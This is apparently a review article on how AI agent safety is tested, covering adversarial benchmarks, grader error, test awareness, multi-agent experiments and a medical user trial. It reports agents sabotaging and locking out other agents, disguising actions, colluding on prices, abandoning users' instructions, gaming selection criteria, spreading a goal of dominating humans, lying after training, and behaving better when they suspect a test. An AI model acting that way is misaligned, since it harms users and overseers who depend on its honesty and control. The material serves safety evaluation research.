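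Extra attempts do not explain the whole increase. Talokar and colleagues also tried an older multi-turn method designed for chatbots, and it scored lower than the single prompt for all five models, even with up to five conversations per prompt. The result of a multi-turn test therefore depends on the simulated adversary's skill, and a low score can result from either a safe agent or a weak adversary.

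To make the number of attempts visible, Talokar and colleagues borrow a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Let S be the number of the first attempt that succeeds. The discovery function is

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s),

the probability that the adversary has succeeded by attempt s. Adding up Dis(s) over ten attempts gives a single figure that is higher when failures come early. Suppose that an adversary defeats one agent in 40% of cases on the first attempt and never afterwards, and defeats another in 40% of cases but only on the tenth attempt. Both agents have a final failure rate of 40%, but the first scores 4.0 and the second 0.4.

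The same study, by Talokar and colleagues, tested agents in six languages other than English and found no consistent evidence that they were easier to misuse in languages with little training data. Earlier research had found this effect in chatbots, where it is well known.

*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also compared its results with static testing, using multi-step attacks on 12 agents. More than 68% of the long attacks succeeded. Attacks with five steps across five environments revealed weaknesses 4.8 times as severe as static tests had estimated. But DREAM searches for the most damaging sequence, and Lu and colleagues describe the result as approaching an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability. The factor of 4.8 therefore compares a near-maximum with a test that made no such search. It is useful to a company that wants to know how bad an attack could get, but it does not help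 to predict the number of incidents.

*AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to turn a law or policy into test questions, study which ones a model fails and write harder ones. Over three rounds, the share of questions about the EU AI Act that GPT-5 answered safely fell from 72.50% to 36.36%. The model had not changed, so the drop measures how much harder the questions became. The system tests how a model answers questions without tools or a changing environment, so the result provides little evidence about how agents act.

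It is also unclear how much of the drop came from studying the model's failures. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 48.60% on a version of the test without this step, which they describe as a static audit. The step accounts for 12 percentage points if the drop is measured from that score, and 36 if it is measured from the first round.

### Newer agents and working software

SAGE, from June 2026, is larger than HAICOSYSTEM and tests newer models. Its 1,072 scenarios cover 16 kinds of risk. For each kind, people wrote seven scenarios and GPT-5.4 wrote 60 more. Jia and colleagues ran 12 agents through every scenario twice, for a total of 25,728 runs. On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. The simulated user pressured the agent in every run, so the 47.1% is also not a rate for ordinary use.

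The rate of unsafe runs varied widely by model and situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were unsafe in fewer than 10% of runs, while the 2024 model Llama 3.3 70B was unsafe in more than 80%. Agents did worst when the context contained misleading information (77.9% unsafe), when they had to stay reliable over a long task (71.5%) and when they had to keep to their original objective (67.7%). They did better when the boundary was explicit, for example when someone interrupted them or when a decision was clearly not theirs to make. A static test can state such a boundary in its prompt, so it is more likely to cover the risks these agents already handled fairly well.

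In July 2026, Feng and colleagues tested four agent products (OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code) on 1,600 cases. An adversary that controlled only the user's messages caused the intended violation in 90.6% of runs. When it could also alter what some tools returned, the rate was 93.9%. The same agents completed 70.5% of legitimate tasks.

Agents did harmful things more reliably than useful ones, but the two rates use different standards. A legitimate task counts as complete only if several conditions hold at the end, while a single harmful effect counts as a violation. Feng and colleagues treat the difference between the rates, about 20 points, as a measure of what an adaptive adversary adds. That does not follow, because completing a task and committing a violation are different outcomes.

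The two studies' results for Claude are also not directly comparable. Claude models had the lowest rates in SAGE, while Claude Code failed in 95.2% of Feng and colleagues' runs when the adversary controlled only the user's messages. But Claude Code is the software around a model, and Feng and colleagues list no Claude models, only GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Qwen 3.7, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. Their conversations were also longer, with up to ten turns compared with four in the main SAGE test. Anyone choosing an agent needs results for the particular combination of model and software.

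### Situations the benchmarks miss

Thousands of scenarios can still miss common problems if they resemble one another. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for gaps in three benchmarks for agents, using four environments from each:

1. For each test case in a benchmark, a language model wrote a rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour.
2. The researchers reduced these rules to a short list that still prevented every failure in the benchmark, and added the list to the agent's instructions.
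3. A language model generated new scenarios for the same tools, mostly with well-meaning or vague users.
4. The agent went through the new scenarios, and the researchers counted the runs that were still unsafe.

More than 20% of the new cases stayed unsafe. For example, an agent might transfer money to an outdated account number. No rule about harmful text would catch this, because the harm comes from the account number the agent passes to the tool.

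The 20% applies only to the cases that Chen and colleagues' generator produced. As they point out, nobody can calculate the share of all unsafe behaviour that benchmarks miss, because the number of possible unsafe situations has no limit. Some of the generated cases may have stayed unsafe because the agent ignored a rule that did apply, and the main experiment used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, which are more likely to do that. However, the researchers kept finding more uncovered cases as they generated more scenarios.

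The server company could have the same problem, since a rule against restarting servers without approval would not prevent the collapse of all ten.

### When the grader is wrong

Most of these rates depend on an automated grader. In HAICOSYSTEM, the grader was 90% accurate when experts checked 100 runs. In AgenticEval, accuracy was between 88% and 91%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how common unsafe runs are. Let p be the true share of unsafe runs, a the probability that the grader catches an unsafe run and b the probability that it wrongly flags a safe one. The measured rate is then

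m = ap + b(1 − p).

Suppose the grader flags 90% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones. If 65% of runs are unsafe, the measured rate is 62%, close to the true rate. If 1% are unsafe, the measured rate is 10.8%, and more than nine in ten flagged runs are actually safe. Errors of this size would hardly affect the overall result of HAICOSYSTEM, but they matter a great deal for safer agents. For the two Claude models that scored below 10% in SAGE, a false-alarm rate of 5% would account for about half of the measured rate or more.

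A safety classifier that works well on one test may do badly on another. Feng and colleagues tried several existing classifiers on their own runs, and one widely used model, LlamaGuard3, was right only 44% of the time. They then trained a classifier on data from their tests. It reached 93% accuracy on their own benchmark but only 62% on a different one.

Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In SAGE, GPT-5.4 wrote scenarios, played the user and served as the main grader, so it could miss the same danger at all three stages. Jia and colleagues therefore added three more graders, two from other developers and one an older OpenAI model. Agreement between pairs of graders was mostly above 0.85, which suggests the grading was consistent, but graders that miss the same dangers also agree. The problem is worse if the grader and the agent are the same model, because the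 grader may overlook an outdated account number for the same reason the agent did. Wang and colleagues add that a grader less capable than the model it judges may miss subtle failures.

Checking the state of the environment avoids some of these errors. Feng and colleagues used programs that first checked what had changed in the software, then the record of tool calls, and used the agent's own words only if neither settled the question. An agent that sent the email and then claimed to have refused would still fail. But a language model wrote these programs, and they check only for the violation that the case specifies. They also did not run when the automated adversary reported failure, so they could not detect a success it had overlooked.

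Some harms also leave no trace in the environment. SAGE automatically recorded forbidden tool calls, but for failures of supervision this record usually showed fewer problems than the graders found. A company that relied only on such records would miss an agent that misled its supervisor without calling a forbidden tool.

### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 2% of the runs it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

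Sandbox tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave elsewhere, because a model that believes nothing is at stake may do things it would otherwise avoid. Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. In incidents from 2026, models mistook real targets for simulated ones.

SAGE (2026) provides indirect evidence that small cues can matter. Jia and colleagues ran every scenario with two versions of the agent's instructions. One told the agent that it was trusted to work independently, and the other told it to pay attention to the safety risks of its actions. Most models behaved more safely with the warning, though it helped little against misleading information. If one sentence about safety has this effect, a model might change its behaviour in a similar way when it infers from an artificial setting that its safety is being tested. The experiment did not test this,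 and the main results of HAICOSYSTEM, STING and SAGE include no measure of test awareness, so their failure rates could be too low or too high.

Simulations contain many possible clues that they are not real, such as invented tool responses that contradict each other or a user who is unusually eager to break a rule. Using real software removes some of these clues, but the user is still simulated.

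### Simulated people and fixed roles

Annotators found the simulated users in HAICOSYSTEM believable in 92% of the sampled runs, but believable users are not necessarily typical. One model played all the users, so those with different names and personalities may still write and react in similar ways. A test could include a plausible angry customer and still misrepresent how many customers get angry, or what they do next. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that simulated users can fully replace people, and trials that compare the two directly show how much they can differ.

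Simulated runs are also short. SAGE's result on reliability over long tasks comes from conversations of at most four turns, though a smaller additional test allowed ten. In the study by Feng and colleagues, half of the runs had about 11 tool calls or fewer. Problems that build up over a whole shift, such as an agent's notes gradually becoming wrong, have little time to appear. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their environments cannot fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real workplaces. They propose moving selected scenarios into copies of real applications, then into limited, monitored work where a person approves consequential actions.

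Each scenario also fixes in advance who takes part and what they may do. In SAGE, the instructions about the agent's authority stay the same for the whole run. But at the server company, one engineer may hand over to another mid-repair, and the second may not know what the first approved.

In all of these studies, the system under test is also a single agent or model. The other models write scenarios, play users, imitate tools or grade the results, and none of the studies examines how several working agents affect one another. A simulated test of the repair agent would normally include mock servers with scripted response times. If the tester added the traffic agent and let both agents act on the same servers, the collapse could appear even if nobody wrote it into the scenario.

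## Controlled experiments with groups of agents

To find out how agents affect each other, researchers have to run them together and, ideally, compare the result with one agent doing the same task alone. Several teams did this in 2026. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports the broadest set of experiments, all using versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model. In this and most similar work, people designed the tasks and sometimes rated the results, but they did not work alongside the agents.

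### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In one experiment, three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program was on a machine that all three could change, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

Each instruction was reasonable on its own, but they conflicted because only one language could be adopted. With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they had done.

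Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome. In each episode, one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. A grader who looked only at the final state would have seen a truce and missed the lockout. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

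The truces varied. In many, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. That would be a good outcome at a company, where a manager could choose a language. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents held a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers handed over the code. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two agents abandoned their users' instructions under a deal the agents had made among themselves.

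The agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, which made lockouts possible. With narrower rights, no agent could have won by force, but more conflicts might have continued until time ran out.

### Copies that make the same choice

Those agents clashed because their instructions differed, but agents with identical instructions can also cause problems by behaving too similarly. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at once on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could talk to each other and were free to build anything impressive, yet more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

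A duplicate branch name does little harm, but copies checking each other would have trouble catching an error shared by 18 of 30 agents.

Agents can overload a shared resource when they all use the same strategy to get more of it. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. At 30 requests a second, about 22 programs could produce that many requests in an hour. The system could accept only a limited number of jobs anyway, so these figures do not show how many an orderly queue would have completed. A tester who saw one agent poll the queue in an otherwise idle system might not have noticed any problem.

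Similar behaviour can also weaken competition. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All had the same wholesale cost, and each had to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

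Anthropic calls both results collusion. The evidence is stronger for the private channel, where the agents discussed how a price war would hurt them all. Matching prices alone could also result from competition, if every seller charged close to cost. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far above cost the prices stayed, and Anthropic gives no figure for this. The result is consistent with the case of the German petrol stations, whose algorithms raised margins without any known agreement.

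Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. One remedy it suggests for crowding is a shared forum where agents can agree on rules. But the pricing experiment suggests that a channel that helps agents share a queue can also help them fix prices.

### A lying source and a private fact

Groups can only use what their members know if the members share information and believe the right reports. Anthropic tested these two requirements separately.

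In the first test, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions about something it could not observe, such as which of two routes was faster. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and because the reports overlapped, its false reports eventually contradicted honest ones. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the result they could have reached by identifying the liar.

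*Under the Influence* (2026) supports this finding with models from other developers. Agents including versions of DeepSeek and Grok averaged between 67% and 74% on tasks such as navigating websites and merging code, but their performance fell significantly when an adviser gave them malicious advice.

The second test used hidden profiles, a type of problem from research on human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and only one agent knew each fact that showed the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. In 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

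This comparison isolates the effect of the group. The models could solve the problem, and the agents together had all the facts, but they failed to combine those facts in discussion. If the four agents had each tossed a coin, at least three would have picked the better option in 31% of episodes, so most of these models scored below chance or only slightly above it.

It might seem that agents simply need to become more sceptical, or more trusting. But scepticism helps against a lying scout and hurts when one colleague has the decisive fact. Suppose that an agent often hears a report from one source that goes against what everyone else says. Let *q* be the share of these reports that are true and *t* the probability that the agent acts on one. If it should act on the true reports and ignore the false ones, its error rate is

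*q*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *q*)*t*.

If half the reports are true, the error rate is 50% whatever the value of *t*. With more trust, the agent ignores fewer true reports but acts on just as many additional false ones. If 70% are true, the agent does best by acting on all of them, and it is still wrong 30% of the time.

The agent can do better only if it treats true and false reports differently. If it acts on 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones, and half are true, its error rate falls to 15%. To tell them apart, it needs further evidence, such as the source's record and interests, or whether the source could have seen something the others could not. At the server company, the repair agent measured response times itself and could compare them with the traffic agent's earlier reports.

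Anthropic notes that people rely on institutions to judge how much to trust each other. A seller with a bad reputation loses customers, and courts give less weight to testimony from interested parties while protecting a lone witness. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Even if agents trusted each other exactly as much as they should, this would not completely solve the hidden-profile problem, because an agent may never mention its private fact or may drop it once the others agree.

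According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus is not proof, but the models did not tend to act on this without a prompt. An agent could therefore answer correctly on a static test of this understanding and still follow a lying scout.

### How majorities persist and ideas spread

A group's initial opinions can matter more than the facts it starts with. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, they told one agent the others' current opinions and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

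Let *m* describe the group's opinion, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of an agent choosing A closely followed

P(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]},

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and *h* how much the model itself leans towards A. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

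When β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60% of the time, so the group tends to end up supporting A. But if 95% of the group already supports B, an agent chooses A only 4% of the time, and the group stays with B. With *h* = 0.3, which is above the boundary of about 0.27 for β = 2, the model's own leaning is strong enough for the group to return to A.

Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues then started groups with a large majority on the wrong side, and the equation correctly predicted which groups would recover.

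The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. In one case, a group of 50 moved to the opposite view and stayed there after the stubborn agents had left. According to the paper's abstract, small numbers of adversarial agents can do this, but this example used 35. "Misaligned" here describes a group that holds the opposite view from the one it would reach from an even split, whether or not that view is harmful.

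*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that removing a belief from a group of agents is harder than preventing it from taking hold. It suggests giving agents a simple prior belief as protection. These results mean that a group can pass a test when it starts from a neutral position but fail when most members start out accepting a false report.

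Agents can spread goals as well as opinions. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, looked at ideas that lead agents to pass them on. Six coding agents shared a project for 30 turns each. One had instructions to spread an ideology and could only send messages. The researchers had used another language model to refine these instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as infected if its final memory file clearly argued for the ideology.

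Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread among agents with nearly every model. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful ideas spread less well. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run, the agents abandoned their programming task to pursue dominance over humans.

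A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. Spread was also much lower when the first agent could reach the rest of the group only through one other agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore call the risk real but currently limited. They add that larger and more capable groups may strain these protections more by giving ideas more opportunities to evolve.

The warning may not be enough on its own. The measure would miss an agent that changed its behaviour without recording the new goal in its memory file. Anderson suggests that the fix may have been easy partly because the ideas that would really arise and spread among agents are hard to simulate. A warning also works only if the agent can recognise the message. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied spread through subliminal prompting, in which text with no apparent connection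 to a concept biases a model towards it. Anderson expects this to be much harder to filter or monitor.

### Organisations of agents

In most companies, a group of agents would divide up a task instead of debating it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this division of labour affects ethical behaviour. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents using the same model.

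In ten of the tasks, a consultancy of managers, specialists and interns had to write a business proposal. Each task was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender or a system that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Recommending false stories brought more views, and treating fewer patients cost less.

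With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, it meant recommending less misinformation or missing fewer cases of sepsis.

Refusals, which get a perfect ethics score, accounted for only about 22% of the single agents' lead over the organisations. On a scale from 1 to 7, the lead was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. The lead also does not seem to come only from the automated grader scoring cautious language higher. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing who had written them gave the single agents 0.72 out of 1 on average and the organisations 0.38, compared with the grader's averages of 0.85 and 0.42. The difference was about a fifth smaller by human judgement, but still large.

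The transcripts suggest how it arose. When a manager divided up a task, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored ethical limits that nobody had written into their part. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. As in the hidden-profile test, one member had the information that mattered and the group did not use it.

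Shen and colleagues found that simple forms of review did not close the gap. In one run of the news task, an agent planned to maximise misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had built a more balanced system itself, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. The organisation's structure also made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy, which had 3 to 16 agents.

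Using a newer model helped greatly on some tasks but not at all on one. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, by the same amount, so the team still behaved worse than the single agent by as much as before. A company that tested only the single agent would have seen an improvement in safety, but could not have known whether the gap between the two had narrowed.

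Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. This is only weak evidence that the OpenAI models are safer in groups, because GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble with basic tasks such as sending emails in the right format.

### Strategic games with other models

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of developers, testing 15 models from seven of them on 1,535 scenarios, including military escalation and election manipulation. The scenarios came from a database of AI risks, and GPT-5.1 fitted each one to a standard game with two players and two choices. In one scenario, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development.

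| Game | Problem | Best joint outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, but both lose if both defect | 47% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation pays most, but only if both sides risk it | 57% |
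| Coordination | Both only need to choose the same option | 80% |
| No Conflict | The same outcome is best for both | 100% |

Overall, the models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of scenarios. In the Battle of the Sexes, they averaged 47%, no better than the 50% expected if both players chose at random.

Models differed most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. General ability did not predict the results. The small Llama 3.2 3B scored 72% across all games, compared with 63% for GPT-5.2.

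The agents in GT-HarmBench never interact. A model answers once for each side, without seeing the other answer, and the researchers combine the two. This is close to a static test, except that the grade depends on both answers. It can show that two reasonable choices lead to a bad result, but not how agents respond to each other over time.

The main results also come from pairing each model with itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores were 6 points lower on average, and the most cooperative models had the largest drops. A company that tests an agent only against copies of itself may therefore overestimate how well it will do with agents that use other models.

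The wording of the scenarios also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Testing models with abstract games could therefore make them look more selfish than they would be in a realistic situation.

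Cobben and colleagues also tested five remedies from economics by describing them in the prompt. The most effective was a trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each side, which raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points. Contracts raised it by only 3 points overall and made outcomes worse in Chicken, where models often refused to give way after reading that the other side would. The rate of mutual disaster in that game rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with non-binding messages. No real mediator or contract was involved, so these results show how models respond to descriptions of them. Working versions could fail in other ways, for instance if the mediator gave bad advice.

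### Simulated towns

Most of these experiments last hours or less, so they cannot show what happens to a group over weeks. Emergence AI, a company that builds agents and software to coordinate them, has run longer simulations. *Emergence World* describes the company's platform as a way to study agents over periods long enough for small effects to compound.

Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* describes the first round, from May 2026. Five simulated worlds, with ten agents each, ran for 15 days under the same rules, which included bans on theft, violence and deception. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The company recorded no violence in the world run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude agents in the mixed world committed theft and intimidation. In the world run by Grok 4.1 Fast, all ten agents were dead within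 four days.

The company released a second round in September. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports eight simulations, while Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven identical worlds in a 16-day trial. This time, the researchers introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley reports that agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the agents.

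*Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news account, adds that the agents made more than 850,000 calls to their models. By the end, the language in every world had changed. Agents using GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while those using Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, sees clear evidence that agents were trying to be less transparent, though shorter messages could also be a quicker way to communicate. Either way, the agents would be harder to follow for a person who has to approve their actions.

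These simulations are among the few that run for weeks and mix models from different developers, but they are weak evidence about any particular model. In the first round, each model had only one world to itself, and a second run could turn out differently. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. Nitta told Verdict that guardrails within models can never be enough and called for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system follows its rules. The results are compatible with that proposal, but the simulations as reported did not test it.

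The most useful result is that the Claude agents behaved differently in the two settings in May. If repeated runs show the same difference, testing a model only in groups of its own copies is a poor way to predict how it will behave among other models.

### More capable models in groups

Groups can achieve more than single agents, which makes their failures more serious. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents using Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, built their own tools and began to specialise. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

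Most of that difference comes from how much and where the group searched, not from cooperation. The group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. However, only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a developer who had tested only separate agents would have missed most of what the group could find. Anderson argues that coordination helps more in real attacks, because many agents can act before the defenders respond.

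Anthropic also let groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

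Opus 4.8's agents had mostly learned to avoid each other. If Anthropic had measured only the share of accepted changes, the agents would have seemed to have learned to cooperate. Avoiding each other may be good enough for a project with separate parts, but the server company's agents can't do this because they all act on the same ten servers.

Training can also replace one group problem with another. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation of competing businesses. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to the combination of that training and other training specific to business. When it left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A developer who makes agents harder to exploit therefore also has to test how they treat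 honest partners and customers.

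## How people change the safety of a system

People took almost no part in the experiments with groups of agents, but in a company they give agents work, approve their actions and are affected by the results. They have three roles. A user makes requests that steer the system. A reviewer approves or stops its actions. An affected person can be harmed without having chosen to take part. At the server company, a customer who asks for a refund is a user and the on-call engineer is a reviewer. If the third agent tells a stranger where a customer's gift is going, whoever lives at that address is an affected person.

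One person can have two roles. A programmer who gives a coding agent a task and then approves its commands is both its user and its reviewer, and may do one job well and the other badly.

### How harm to users builds up

Ibrahim and colleagues argue for interactive testing because some harms develop over many exchanges. Their main example is a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the student may come to depend on the companion and let it shape her decisions.

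Small effects can add up, as when a manager repeatedly reads slightly biased advice and gradually changes how he judges job applicants. Similarly, one warm reply does no harm, but a user who grows attached to a sympathetic model and relies on it for months may put off seeking professional help.

Tests would need varied users as well as longer conversations to measure such harms. Most tests assume a single, universal user, although models adjust to the people they talk to. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user seemed to be, and gave more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English. A tester who writes every prompt in the same voice would miss both problems.

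A grader who reads only the text can establish that a reply contains manipulative language, but not that it changed anyone's decision. To demonstrate harm, researchers have to show that the model's behaviour caused a change in a person. They can ask people about their beliefs and feelings, record what people do, or assess what people and the model produce together.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, but testers would not have to repeat them every time. Once an experiment has linked a pattern of language to harm, testers can look for that pattern with a cheap static test. Logs of real conversations also provide evidence and are large enough to contain rare events, but companies seldom share them, they raise privacy concerns, and they rarely establish causes. Ibrahim and colleagues support their argument with examples, so their paper does not show how common these harms are.

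### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, had to choose the care they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

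The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group provided 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with simulated users.

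| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used models chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming relevant medical conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. For example, if 33% of the people who used models named one, about 46% of the control group would have.

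Users often left out information the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message described only part of the case, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario.

Users also often failed to pick out the right suggestions. Even if every correct final answer had come from the model, users would have included only about half of the model's correct suggestions in their answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were relevant. The users' own lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

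Small differences in wording sometimes had serious consequences. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between 95% and 34.5% may overstate how much accuracy fell when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The participants were also not ill. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

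Trained users may do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 medical students. The top diagnosis was correct in 77.5% of cases for students with a language model, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% and 0%. The students probably knew better than untrained users which details to mention, and their cases were harder to solve with general knowledge. But training alone does not ensure a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance did not help radiologists read chest X-rays, even though the AI alone did better than the radiologists did with or without it.

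### How badly simulated users predicted real ones

The simulated users in the medical trial were too successful and too uniform. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, and in 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. Their average success rate of 57.3% was almost the same as that of the models alone, which suggests that little information was lost when one model described symptoms to another.

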